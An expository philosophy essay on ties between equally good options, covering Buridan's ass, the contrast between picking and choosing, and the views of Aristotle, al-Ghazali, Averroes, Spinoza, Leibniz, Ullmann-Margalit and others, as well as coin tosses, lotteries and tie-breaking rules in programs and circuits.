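# Picking and choosing between equal options, and the problem of Buridan's ass

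## What a tie is, and what it means to pick rather than choose

A tie is a situation in which two or more options are equally good by the standard of whoever has to take one of them. Two identical cups on a kitchen shelf are a tie for most people who want coffee. Wanting coffee is a reason to take a cup, and so is the fact that the cups are clean and within reach, but each of these reasons supports the left and right cups equally. Wanting coffee more strengthens the reason to take a cup, but it doesn't give a reason to take the left one rather than the right one.

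People still take a cup, usually without noticing that there was anything to decide. Philosophers have argued since the Middle Ages about how they do this, because reasons don't seem to fully explain the act. Computer engineers encountered a related problem in circuits that must settle on one of two outputs, and programmers face it whenever two options get the same score. The puzzle is usually called Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan and an animal that starves between two bales of hay.

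### Choosing, picking and selection

To *choose* is to take an option because one's reasons or preferences favour it over the others, as when someone takes a clean cup instead of a dirty one. To *pick* is to take one of several options between which one is indifferent, with no reason for taking that one rather than another, as when someone takes one of two clean, identical cups. *Selection* covers both, so a bystander who cannot tell whether someone chose or picked a cup can still say that the person selected it.

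The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the contrast between picking and choosing in a 1977 paper. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, says the paper greatly influenced his own work and that people pick everywhere, including in grocery stores, online, and even in the voting booth. People can pick between options that differ. Two candidates for a minor office, for example, have different names and histories, but a voter who does not care which of them wins is still picking.

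Most ties occur in small decisions. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* argues that the prevailing theory of decision fits mainly medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones each need separate treatment. But ties aren't small by definition. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally also faces a tie, and may well want to toss a coin rather than treat whoever is nearer.

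The political theorist Peter Stone distinguishes tossing a coin from picking. In *The Concept of Picking* (2011), he holds that a person whose reasons run out must fall back on some causal process unrelated to reasons, and that a formal lottery is different from simply picking. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014), he lists four ways of proceeding when reasons fail to single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. A broader usage is more convenient for discussing both people and machines. On that usage, the coin-tosser also picks, since nothing about the left cup favours it. The coin is the *tie-breaker*, meaning whatever in fact settles which of the tied options the person or machine takes. A tie-breaker can also be a rule, a habit, the position of the options, or noise in a nerve or a wire.

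### True ties, near ties and incomparable options

In a *true tie*, the options are exactly equal by the agent's own standard. For a drinker who cares only about how much a cup holds, a blue 300-millilitre cup and a green one are truly tied, because their difference in colour doesn't matter. The philosopher Marc Champagne (2015) argues in *Don't Be an Ass* that the agent's preferences must balance, not the amounts of material, so a trace of extra material in one option need not change its value. On his account, an agent reaches a tie when the options match perfectly or when the agent stops caring about the differences, whichever comes first. True ties are therefore much easier to find than perfect physical copies.

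A true tie also breaks if one option is made even slightly better. If the green cup is replaced with one that holds 310 millilitres, the drinker has a reason to take it. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) rely on the same behaviour in *Choosing how to choose* when they add a single pound to a gamble worth millions. An agent who was truly indifferent would now prefer the gamble with the extra pound.

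A *near tie* is a case in which the options differ by so little that noise, rounding or inattention can reverse their order. Suppose that one cup is worth 7.00 to the drinker and another 7.01, and that the drinker misjudges each cup's worth by a random amount, with every error between −0.05 and +0.05 equally likely. The worse cup will then seem better about two times in five. Rounding can instead turn a near tie into an exact one. A program that stores the two scores to one decimal place records 7.0 for both.

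The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference around differences too small to notice. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. Luce's counterexample, as Suzuki (2010) presents it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser’s Preference Logic*, is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first has one cube of sugar, each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last has five cubes. A drinker who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

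The formal version gives each option x a value u(x) and the agent a threshold δ, the largest difference that still goes unnoticed. The agent prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

and is indifferent when neither option beats the other by more than δ. Say that the drinker wants as little sugar as possible within the row and notices only differences of more than half a cube. Then a cup with 1.0 cubes and a cup with 1.4 leave the drinker indifferent, and so do a cup with 1.4 and a cup with 1.8, but the drinker prefers the cup with 1.0 to the cup with 1.8. If the pairs had been true ties, this could not happen, because exact equality does carry over from pair to pair. A sincere report of "I don't mind which" is therefore weak evidence of a true tie. It may only mean that the difference was below the threshold.

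Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options "incommensurable" and reserves "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between them. In its example, someone finds neither cereal nor oatmeal better for breakfast. Adding a few raisins would improve the cereal but may still not make it better than the oatmeal. If the two breakfasts had been equally good, the raisins would have made the cereal better than the oatmeal. Some philosophers deny that such cases exist and attribute the difficulty of comparing the options to ignorance or vague words.

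The raisins make a good test for a true tie, but a failed test does not prove that the options are incomparable. Luce's drinker, with the half-cube threshold, can fail it too. This person is indifferent between cups with 1.6 and 1.2 cubes. If the sweeter cup is cut from 1.6 cubes to 1.0, the drinker notices and welcomes the improvement, but still doesn't find that cup noticeably better than the one with 1.2. The pattern of answers is the same as at breakfast, although every cup has an exact place on a single sugar scale.

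### The two problems in the story of the ass

A hungry ass stands exactly midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one rather than the other, so it goes to neither and starves.

The story is usually told as one about symmetry. The ass has exactly as much reason to go to the left bale as to the right, and a creature that moves only when it has a reason to prefer one side can never move. This is the same problem as the two cups, except that the result of not picking is worse, because the ass starves.

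In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) found a different problem in the same scene, one that concerns time and does not depend on the ass's reasons or preferences. Suppose one bale is at position 0 on a line and the other is at position 1. The ass can start anywhere in between, so its starting position is a continuous input, but it must make a discrete decision, one bale or the other, before it starves. Lamport argues that if the ass's later position depends continuously on its starting position, then for any deadline there are some starting positions from which it will not have reached either bale in time.

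A rule that the ass goes left when the bales are equally near solves the symmetry problem, since it covers the one position in which nothing else favoured a side. It doesn't solve the time problem, because the ass must still establish whether it is at the midpoint or slightly to the right of it, which is again a discrete decision about a continuous input. Lamport argues that such proposals push the decision back one level. A strong liking for the left bale would not help either. It might move the point of balance from 0.5 to 0.6, and an ass that started close enough to 0.6 would have the same problem.

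Being indifferent between the answers doesn't guarantee a decision in time either. In Lamport's main example from computing, a processor has to determine, before its next instruction, whether an outside device has signalled for attention. Both answers are acceptable, because it makes little difference whether the processor deals with the signal now or one instruction later, but it can still fail to reach either answer in time. The same problem can also arise when the options have very different consequences, as when a driver must judge whether to cross a railway line ahead of a train.

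Some ties pose no time problem. When a program compares two whole numbers already in memory, the voltage for each bit is clearly in the range for 0 or the range for 1. If both numbers are 7, the comparison finishes as quickly as any other, and the program needs only a rule for what to do next.

### Three questions, and three parties who might know the answer

Cups, circuits and programs have little in common physically, but for each we can ask whether the tie is real, what settles it, and who can know what settles it.

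Whether a tie is real depends on the agent's standard, and an investigator can easily spoil the evidence by looking for it. Champagne considers an experimenter who stops a shopper as she reaches for a tin and points out that it weighs slightly less than the one next to it. She may well change her mind, but the experimenter has given her a new decision to make and learned little about the original one.

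In a tie, an agent's reasons narrow the options down to a set, and something else must cause the agent to take one member of it. Pettigrew and colleagues make this precise with what they call a picking strategy, a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. They imagine an investor who leaves instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which offers will come up. The instruction "Do something my preferences permit" is incomplete whenever the investor's preferences permit more than one act.

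Their device covers more than ties, since some decision theories permit several acts that are not equally good. One such theory, E-Admissibility, permits any act that is best on at least one of the probability estimates the agent takes seriously. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, by the theory's own standards, the agent should not simply randomise among the permitted acts. This constraint does not apply to a true tie between acts of equal expected value. Every way of breaking the tie has the same expected value, so the agent's preferences don't single out a strategy, unless the agent cares how the picking is done.

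An agent facing a tie is well placed to know that it does not care which option it gets, but it may not know what made it take one over the other. Someone who follows an explicit rule of always taking the left cup knows what broke the tie, while someone who just reached for a cup may not.

Another is a designer with full access to the mechanism. If a program returns the first of its highest-scoring options, the designer can predict the result from the order of the list. If it uses a pseudorandom generator, the designer can compute the result from the seed, the starting number that determines the generator's whole sequence. If it uses electrical noise, the designer knows that the noise will settle the tie but not which option will result. Nobody currently has this kind of access to how a human being picks.

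The remaining party, an outside observer who knows only what the agent wants, can predict that a rational agent will take one of the tied best options, but not which one. Ties are an exception to Champagne's observation that one should be able to predict a rational agent's decision if its preferences and circumstances are known and stay fixed. Suppose the observer knows that a drinker values the left cup at 7, the right cup at 7 and a chipped cup at 4. The observer can rule out the chipped cup, but the information stays the same if the names "left" and "right" are exchanged. Any argument from it that the drinker will take the left cup would therefore work equally well for the right cup, so no such argument can be sound.

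The information also doesn't support a fifty-fifty forecast, except as an expression of ignorance. The drinker may have taken the left cup every morning for ten years. An observer who had watched those mornings could predict the next one very well, but the prediction would be based on the drinker's habits rather than on what the drinker wants.

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference between picking and choosing. Eighteen people rated a range of non-profit organisations, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, the key decided which organisation would receive $1,000. In others, both organisations received $500 whichever key the person pressed, so the two key presses were tied even when the person much preferred one organisation. The key presses agreed with the earlier ratings 91% of the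 time when they decided the donation and 52% of the time when they did not, where chance would give 50%.

The results for close and distant pairs are consistent with this. When people had rated the two organisations very differently, their consequential decisions matched the ratings 99% of the time. When the ratings were similar, the figure fell to 83%, roughly as expected for near ties. In the blocks without consequences, the figures were 54% and 49%, so the ratings predicted which key people would press hardly better than chance. Maoz and colleagues allow that the 54% may reflect a slight pull from some people's preferences, so some of those presses may not have been pure picks.

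## Two equal dates, two equal bales: can anyone act without a preference?

The ass and its two bales were a late addition to the puzzle. The oldest surviving version is part of an argument about why the Earth stays where it is.

### A man between food and drink

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle, in *On the Heavens*, asked why the whole Earth stays still when any loose piece of it falls. One answer came from Anaximander, an earlier Greek philosopher, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

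1. The Earth is at the centre of the universe and stands in the same relation to every point on the edge.
2. Movement in one direction would therefore be no more appropriate than movement in any other.
3. The Earth cannot move in opposite directions at once.
4. Therefore the Earth stays still.

Aristotle compares this with two other cases. In one, a hair supposedly never breaks, however hard it is pulled, as long as the tension is even. In the other, a man is very hungry and just as thirsty, but equally far from food and drink, and therefore has to stay where he is.

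Aristotle calls Anaximander's theory "ingenious but not true". He objects that nothing in the argument depends on what the Earth is made of, so fire at the centre ought to stay there too, yet fire moves outward. He adds that even perfect symmetry would not guarantee rest, because a body has parts. The fire could break up, with each quarter moving to the corresponding quarter of the edge. Aristotle never says that the man would walk over and eat, though readers often take the example as a joke at Anaximander's expense. Perini-Santos, in *Un supplément d’âne*, repeats the historian Jonathan Barnes's description of the passage as a "reductio ad asininum".

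Perini-Santos finds a general principle behind the argument about the Earth and calls it the "principle of justice". Suppose that a and b both have a property F, and that a would have some further property G because it has F. Then, other things being equal, either a and b both have G or neither does. The Earth can't move in every direction at once, so under this principle it moves in none. Likewise, a man who can't divide himself between food and drink goes to neither. Aristotle's fire can split, so it could satisfy the principle by moving in every direction.

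The fourteenth-century English philosopher William of Ockham applied this principle to natural causes. If nothing is in the way, a natural cause equally related to several things of the same kind acts on all of them or on none. A stove midway between two cold hands, for example, warms both. But Ockham exempted free agents, who he thought could choose one of two equivalent options.

### Two dates and a will that tells like from like

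The Persian theologian al-Ghazali had defended a similar power of the will more than two centuries before Ockham, in a dispute over whether the world had a beginning. His opponents in the *Tahafut al-Falasifa*, philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle, argued that the world must always have existed, because all the moments at which God might have created it were alike and nothing could have singled one out.

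Al-Ghazali answered that a will by nature distinguishes a thing from its like, and that asking why it does so is like asking why knowledge takes in what is knowable. The philosophers, as he presents them, found this self-contradictory, since two things are alike only if nothing distinguishes them. They added that no human will can do this either. They argued that a thirsty man with two equally suitable glasses of water in front of him can take one only if he thinks it is prettier, lighter or nearer his right hand, or if some other cause, "apparent or invisible", distinguishes it.

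Al-Ghazali replied with a man and two dates:

1. The man wants both dates equally and cannot take both.
2. We can suppose that neither date is prettier, nearer or easier to take.
3. The man will still take one of them.
4. Neither his desire nor the dates themselves favour the one he takes.
5. Therefore he has a capacity to distinguish between like things.

He also tried to reject the two obvious replies. He argued that it is nonsense to say the man could not want the dates equally, because we can suppose that he does, and that it is plainly absurd to say he would gaze at them for ever. The second argument is fairly persuasive, but the first is too quick. Being able to suppose that a man wants two dates equally doesn't show that anyone ever has, just as being able to suppose a frictionless floor doesn't show that anyone has walked on one.

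He argued that his opponents had the same difficulty in their astronomy. They believed that the heavens were a uniform sphere turning on two fixed poles. But any two opposite points on a uniform sphere could have been the poles, and the outermost sphere could have turned from west to east instead of east to west. If something settled those matters when the options did not differ, the philosophers could hardly object to a will that did the same.

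In the twelfth century, the Andalusian philosopher Averroes replied in his *Tahafut al Tahafut* that there is no tie in the heavens, because each sphere is a living being whose poles belong where they are, just as an animal's legs do. Few people would accept that now, but his reply about the dates has lasted better. He says that to distinguish one date from the other would be to prefer it. But the man's only relevant preference is for taking a date over leaving both, and either date satisfies it. So the man takes a date without preferring it to the other, and he needs no special capacity to tell like from like.

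Averroes seems right that the man can eat without a reason to take one date rather than the other. But the man still takes one of them, and Averroes doesn't explain why he takes that one.

A modern proposal that Champagne criticises has the same gap. The social theorist Jon Elster imagines someone who likes a red and a blue umbrella equally and prefers either to a raincoat. If we treat the two umbrellas as a single option, "an umbrella", this person has a clear best choice. Champagne objects that the person can see two umbrellas, and that nobody has given a principled reason for grouping these two options rather than all three. Grouping them shows why the person need not stand in the rain, but it doesn't explain which umbrella the person takes. A complete account has to name a tie-breaker. According to *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that it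 must be random.

### Buridan's will, and someone else's ass

The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, although the ass appears nowhere in his writings. He did write about the will's power to wait.

According to Buridan, the intellect judges how good the options are, and the will cannot choose the lesser good except through ignorance or some impediment. But when it is unclear how good an option is, the will can put off its choice. De Wulf's *History of Medieval Philosophy* says the will may delay as often as it pleases and order reason to look again, although once it accepts reason's judgement it necessarily takes the greater apparent good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* gives a narrower reading, in which the will can delay only if the intellect judges that more thought would be good.

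The encyclopedia's best explanation for the example of the ass is that later critics invented it to parody the idea that freedom could consist in doing nothing. In the parody, an ass that exercises this freedom between two bales starves.

The joke works better against Buridan as De Wulf describes him. If the will can always delay, the ass can delay until it starves. On the narrower reading, the ass can delay only if its intellect judges that further thought is better than eating, which is plainly false for a starving animal. But that only gives the ass a reason to stop deliberating. If the will must take the greater good and neither bale is better, Buridan's theory still doesn't explain how the ass could choose which one to eat.

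### Spinoza, Bayle and Leibniz

Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, denied that people have free will. Critics of that view could ask him what a man would do if the causes acting on him were equally balanced, as they are for the ass. In his *Ethics*, Spinoza accepts that the man would die of hunger and thirst. He argues that a man acts only if something determines him to act, and in a perfect balance nothing determines him to go one way rather than the other.

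Spinoza says he doesn't know whether such a man would be more like an ass than a man, just as he doesn't know what to think of someone who hangs himself, or of children, fools and madmen. Champagne reads him as holding that it would be irrational to regard two options as truly equal. That does not fit the passage well, because Spinoza allows that the options are equal and accepts that the man would die. Instead, he protects his position by describing the case narrowly. The man feels *nothing but* hunger and thirst, and perceives *nothing but* this food and this drink at equal distances. Nobody at a dinner table has ever been in that condition, because people there also have memories, hear noises and feel other sensations.

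The French philosopher Pierre Bayle, writing later in the same century, thought the ass and the dates were artificial examples and that ordinary life supplied plenty of better ones. People constantly have to take one thing or another when they don't care which, and they do it without trouble. If so, acting cannot require a preference. Bayle also concluded that a person who can decide without any reason for preferring one option has free will.

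Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted that people manage perfectly well in such cases, but he denied that the cases were ties. His argument depends on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise:

1. Whatever a person does has a sufficient reason.
2. If the person's inclinations balanced exactly, there would be no sufficient reason to take one option rather than the other, and the person would take neither.
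3. People do take one.
4. Therefore their inclinations did not balance exactly.

People often notice no difference between the options, so Leibniz had to explain their choices by "small perceptions", slight impressions below the level of awareness that are always present and tip the balance. Champagne quotes his claim in the *Theodicy* that there is "always a prevailing reason which prompts the will to its choice." Al-Ghazali's opponents had already left room for this kind of explanation when they allowed that the thirsty man's choice could have an "invisible" cause.

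Earlier in the century, René Descartes gave a related diagnosis. He wrote that indifference is the lowest grade of freedom and a sign of some defect in knowledge, because someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would never be indifferent. This is plausible for two medicines, where more knowledge may well show that one is better, but much less plausible for two dates, because someone who knew everything about them might only become more certain that either would do.

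### Three answers to one conflict

Most of these philosophers were responding to a conflict between three statements, each of which looks reasonable:

- True ties occur.
- A person in a true tie can still take one of the options.
- Nobody takes one option rather than another unless something favours it.

If all three statements were true, a person in a tie could take an option that something favoured, even though nothing favours either option in a tie. So at least one of the statements is false or needs a more careful reading.

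| Answer | Who gives it | What they reject | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action follows | Spinoza | That a person in a tie can take an option | Why nobody starves in front of two dates |
| The will breaks the tie | Al-Ghazali, Ockham | That something must favour the option | Why the will settles on this date and not that one |
| There was never a tie | Leibniz, al-Ghazali's opponents | That true ties occur | What the hidden difference was, and why it counted |

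Spinoza can explain why nobody starves between equal options, since real people perceive far more than the man in his example and something else always moves them. But this brings his account of real choices close to Leibniz's. They agree that a perfectly balanced man would not move, and differ mainly over whether such a man is possible.

Al-Ghazali attributes to the will a capacity to tell like from like, but this capacity would explain a reach to the left and a reach to the right equally well. From it we can conclude only that the man will take a date, which we knew already. Al-Ghazali could repeat that it's a mistake to ask for more, since this is simply what a will does. He may be right about what the word "will" means, but it is still reasonable to ask why the man's arm moved in one direction rather than the other.

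Averroes and Bayle do not quite belong in any row. Both accept that a person can take an option without preferring it to the other, and Averroes adds that this is why the man needs no special power of the will. Neither says much about what settles the matter, but they do bring out an ambiguity in the third statement. "Something favours it" could mean that the person has a reason to take that option, or only that something causes the person to take it.

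### Does a hidden cause amount to a reason?

A *cause* of a selection is whatever makes it happen. A *reason*, as the word is used here, is something that counts in favour of an option by the agent's own standard. One fact can be both. A cup's cleanness may lead a drinker to take it and also make it the better cup for her. But many causes are not reasons. A step can make someone trip without counting in favour of tripping.

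Suppose a drinker takes the right-hand of two cups because sunlight glints on its rim and draws her eye, though she doesn't notice this. If she likes shiny things and would be slightly happier with the brighter cup, the glint is a small reason she overlooked, and the cups were not truly tied.

Now suppose she cares only about the coffee. If the sun had been lower, the glint would have fallen on the left cup, and she would have taken that one and done just as well by her own standard. A brighter glint might draw her hand more reliably, but it would not make the cup any better. So the cups really were tied, and the glint broke the tie only by causing her to take one of them.

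Leibniz's small perceptions could be like either of these glints. If they are only causes, the principle of sufficient reason can still hold as a claim about causes, and there can still be true ties, because a tie is a balance of reasons. The third statement then no longer conflicts with the other two. To rule out ties, Leibniz must show that small perceptions matter to the person in every case, and never equally on both sides. He could point out that a perception, unlike a shove, may be faintly pleasant or uncomfortable. For example, reaching across one's body for the farther cup is a little awkward, and most people would rather not do it. Some perceptions are surely like this, but it's hard to see why there must be one in every case.

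Champagne objects instead that philosophers assume hidden influences only to save a theory. They are convinced that something must have tipped the balance, so when a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup, they infer an unconscious pull. Nobody will ever find out what the pull was. He compares this to adding epicycles, the extra circles astronomers used to make an old model of the heavens fit what they saw. He grants that unnoticed influences exist and that experiments support them, but he rejects the assumption that there must be one whenever the options look perfectly balanced. Hidden pulls might even be equal and opposite, which would leave the shopper still evenly balanced between the tins. He thinks it is no more extravagant to accept that people can simply pick, and that such an act may be its own cause, than to assume a hidden pull.

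This is a strong objection to Leibniz, who claimed to know that there was always a prevailing reason. It is weaker against Elster, who suggested that people pick because of "perceptual salience or some other value-neutral feature of the situation". Champagne replies that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. But a value-neutral feature gives the shopper no reason to want one tin more than the other. If a bright label catches her eye and she doesn't care about labels, she is still picking.

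A determinist, who holds that earlier causes fix every event, can add that we believe something caused the shopper's arm to move left because of what we know about arms, not because of the puzzle. We can't explain why a particular roll of a die came up four either, but nobody concludes that the die can tell its faces apart.

The determinist can also answer the point about equal and opposite pulls. A shopper's preferences balance easily because she cares about only a few features of a tin, but the causes acting on her are much harder to balance. Every influence on her eyes, nerves and muscles would have to cancel out, and keep cancelling out while she breathed, blinked and shifted her weight. Champagne's frozen shopper is possible, but she would probably not stay frozen for long.

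Champagne is right that "there must have been some cause" explains little, and no single pick could refute it. A particular cause is easier to test. If shoppers take the tin nearer the right hand, swapping two identical tins should change which one they take, and psychologists have run experiments on such influences. The claim that an act causes itself can't be tested this way, because it is equally consistent with taking either tin.

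The same distinction between reasons and causes weakens Bayle's argument from indifferent selections to free will. His everyday examples show that people can act without a reason to prefer one option. They would show that people can act free of causes only if nothing else determined the selection, and a shopper can't tell that just from feeling no preference.

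## Identical soup cans: picking as a kind of action

The older arguments were mostly about whether anyone could take one of two equal things. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser started from everyday cases in which people clearly do. They asked what kind of act this is and whether people could avoid it by tossing a coin.

### Choosing the soup, picking the can

By their definition, which Sunstein quotes, a person chooses when "differences in one's preferences" settle what they take. A picker has no such differences. Ullmann-Margalit later illustrated picking with a guest who is offered a bowl of identical sweets. The guest may take only one, doesn't mind which, and would rather have a sweet than go without. All three conditions matter. A guest who could take the whole bowl wouldn't need to select a sweet, and a guest who liked one sweet better would choose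 it. If the guest didn't care about having a sweet, taking none would be another equally good option, so it wouldn't be puzzling if the guest did nothing.

The standard example of picking is a shopper at a supermarket shelf of Campbell's soup. She usually has reasons for buying soup rather than bread, and tomato rather than mushroom, but no reason for taking the third can of tomato from the left rather than another. In philosophers' terms, she chooses the *type* (tomato soup) and picks the *token* (the individual can). She does both with one movement of the arm, so whether that action counts as choosing or picking depends on which alternatives one has in mind.

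Mass production makes cases like this very common. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that commercial societies would be much harder to navigate if people tried to choose every time. A shopper looking for the best of forty identical cans would have to make thirty-nine comparisons and would find no difference.

The paper also covers options that are not alike. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes two such cases. In one, a person may open one of two doors that look the same, and a treasure lies behind one of them. Suppose the treasure is worth £1,000 and she has no idea which door it is behind. Each door is then worth £500 to her before she opens it, so they tie exactly, although she will care a great deal about what she finds.

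In the other case, the options may not be equal, but the person decides that finding out how they differ isn't worth the time. Someone booking a hotel could compare rooms and prices, and would probably find that one hotel was better, but she takes any that will do. If an evening of comparing would on average find her a hotel worth £5 more, and she values the evening at £30, she has a good reason to pick. Sunstein similarly thinks that government officials are sometimes right to pick.

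According to Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, a shopper who wants a can but is indifferent between them takes the one her attention shifts to, and it shifts either for no reason or for reasons unrelated to that can's merits. This account needs no special power of telling like from like, because the shift of attention happens to the shopper. It also fits their definition, since looking at a can need not make her like it more. But the account seems incomplete. People often look along a whole row before they reach, so something must also explain why she reaches during this glance and not the previous one. And a shift that is unrelated to reasons may still be predictable, for example if a shopper always looks first at the can straight in front of her.

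### Matching the coin to the cans

Someone who dislikes acting without a reason might toss a coin instead, with heads for the left can and tails for the right. If the coin lands heads, she now has a reason to take the left can.

In a 1913 essay about a passage in Descartes, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath recommended drawing lots when reasons don't settle a choice. Descartes had advised travellers lost in a forest to keep walking in one direction, even if they had picked it by chance, because they would at least end up somewhere. Neurath thought that people are often in the travellers' position, since insight rarely singles out one course of action. Drawing lots can then give them an "auxiliary motive" for acting, which he thought more honest than looking for omens or inventing a reason. Elster (1987) similarly argues in *Taming Chance* that people are very reluctant to admit that reason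 has limits, and would rather go through its rituals.

Rescher went further than Neurath by arguing that tossing a coin is the rational way to choose, as well as a way to get the traveller moving. When a person has no more reason to take one option than the other, he argued, the method of selection should favour neither, and random selection meets this requirement while still producing a result.

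Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser replied that a coin does not get rid of picking:

1. A coin lands heads or tails, not left or right, so the shopper must first match its sides to the cans.
2. She can do this in two ways: heads for the left can and tails for the right, or the reverse.
3. She has no reason to prefer either matching, because she has no reason to prefer either can.
4. She could toss a second coin to settle the matching, but she would then have to match that coin's sides to the two matchings.
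5. The same goes for a third coin and every later one.
6. So if she is ever to take a can in this way, she must at some point pick a matching.

Step 3 holds even if the coin is bent. If it lands heads with probability p, and each can is worth v to her, then either matching has an expected value of

p × v + (1 − p) × v = v

and she has nothing to choose between them. With more cans, the problem gets bigger. Someone who uses a die to settle on one of six cans can match faces to cans in 720 ways, all equally good, so she has exchanged a tie among six options for a tie among 720.

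Elster accepts the argument and uses it to correct Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who wrote a treatise on lotteries in 1619. Gataker noticed that people often draw lots using a past event whose outcome they don't know. He concluded that, since even God can't change the past, lottery results do not in general show God's particular will. Elster replies that God could have influenced the matching instead.

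The argument is sound, but tossing a coin still has a point. If the shopper picks a can directly, she settles which one she gets. If she picks which can goes with heads and then tosses a fair coin, she has still picked, but her pick favours neither can, because each has a chance of one half either way.

Suppose the shopper follows a fixed rule of always taking the leftmost can. Only one can is leftmost, so she has nothing to match or pick at the shelf. But always taking the rightmost can would have served her just as well, so if she adopted the left rule for no particular reason, she picked the rule. This is still an efficient way to pick, because picking the rule once settles every later row of cans.

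She could have the rule without ever having picked it. She may have had a reason to adopt it, such as finding cans on the left slightly easier to reach. In that case she chose the rule, and the cans were not quite tied. Or she may never have adopted it, and may start from the left because she learned to read that way. Her habit would then have a cause, but nobody would have selected it. Similarly, someone who learned as a child to assign heads to the option mentioned first doesn't have to pick which option goes with which side of the coin.

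So a rule or habit can stop the regress, provided that its origin was not itself a pick. The coin argument shows only that nobody can replace picking by setting up a new random device for each tie. Once the shopper has a rule of taking the left can, that rule is no longer quite tied with a rule of taking the right one. Switching would take some effort and gain her nothing, so she has a small reason to keep her rule, however she acquired it. The rule still won't settle the choice when one can is directly above the other.

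### Soup cans and kidneys

Rescher's case for random selection seems too strong when applied to identical soup cans. Tossing a coin won't get the shopper a better can, and it takes longer than reaching for one. His case is more persuasive when the choice is between people.

One of Elster's examples is a hospital that uses a lottery to allocate kidneys for transplantation. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally. A doctor who picks one of them has no good reason to favour either, but bad reasons may still influence her. She might favour the patient who looks more like her without noticing. Tossing a coin stops bad reasons from affecting the decision, and it excludes no good ones because she had none.

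This works only if the doctor fixes the matching before she knows the result and can't influence the toss. Elster tells the story of Darius, who agreed with his rivals that the Persian throne should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius made sure his horse had already been there with a mare. To prevent such cheating, Elster suggests having one party propose the event and another match its outcomes to the options, and using a past event, which nobody can tamper with.

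Even an honest lottery may not be random. In the American military draft of 1940, officials drew from serial numbers 1 to 9,000, and none of the first 2,400 numbers drawn was between 300 and 600. Chance alone would practically never produce this.

Picking and randomizing are two of the four ways of proceeding that Stone distinguishes. The four are not equally useful in a true tie.

| Form | What the person does | How it works in a true tie |
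|---|---|---|
| Picking | Simply takes one of the options | It is quick, but unnoticed influences can affect the result |
| Randomizing | Uses a coin, a die or a lottery | It keeps those influences out, once someone has matched outcomes to options |
| Deferring | Leaves the selection to someone else | It works if the other person has a preference or is willing to pick |
| Judging | Goes by a sense of which option is better, without being able to say why | There is nothing for the person to sense, since neither option is better |

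Judging is useful when options differ in ways that a person can detect but not put into words. Expert chicken sexers, for example, can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot explain how. But if two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a doctor's hunch that one has the better claim must be wrong. If she defers instead, she may hand the decision to someone with worse prejudices than her own.

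Many people nevertheless dislike tossing a coin for anything serious. The economist Robert Aumann observed in 1987 that it is hard to believe serious people would make important decisions this way. One possible explanation is that it feels like a loss of control. But someone who tosses a coin still decides whether to toss it, which options to include and how likely each should be. If she wants only a small chance of having to work tonight, she can agree to work only if the coin lands heads three times in a row, which has a probability of one in eight. She gives up control over the result, but if her options are truly tied, that control was worth nothing to her except as a way of avoiding the coin.

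### A reason to take one, and a reason to take this one

As with the two cups of coffee, the shopper's reason for taking one of the cans supports each of them equally. It can therefore be rational for her to take the left can, even though she has no reason to take it over the right one. If a friend asks why she took the left can instead of going home without any soup, she has an answer, but she has none if the friend asks why she didn't take the right can instead.

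Picking looks irrational on the principle that it is rational to do one thing rather than another only if one has stronger reasons to do it. Dellsén and Sharadin (2017) state this principle in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* and report that philosophers generally reject it. The principle would leave the shopper with no rational option. She could not rationally take either can, because she has no stronger reason to take it than to take the other. Nor could she rationally leave both, because she has less reason to do that than to take either one.

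A weaker principle avoids the problem. Under it, an option is rational as long as the person doesn't have stronger reasons for some other option. She may then take either can but should not go home hungry.

Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, asks separately whether the ass *can* take one bale and whether it can do so rationally, and answers yes to both. Champagne thinks the word "rational" doesn't really apply to picking. Stone (2011) holds that picking and choosing are equally desirable in the right circumstances but need different kinds of justification. Stone's position seems the most useful. A shopper who chose her can would justify it by saying what made it better than the others. If she picked it, she can say that she saw nothing better on the shelf and that looking any harder wasn't worth her time. This justification is complete, even though she could have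 given it for any other can in the row.

### Deciding on something without preferring it

Someone who picks the can on the left deliberately presumably intends to take it, but seems not to prefer it to the others. This appears to conflict with the view, held by some philosophers, that to intend something is to prefer it to the alternatives or to judge that it is better.

The difficulty is easier to see when someone picks in advance. Suppose a woman plans to have lunch tomorrow at one of two bakeries she likes equally, and wants to tell a friend where to meet her. She settles on the one in Mill Street, and can now make further plans, such as which bus to catch. Does she now prefer that bakery to the other?

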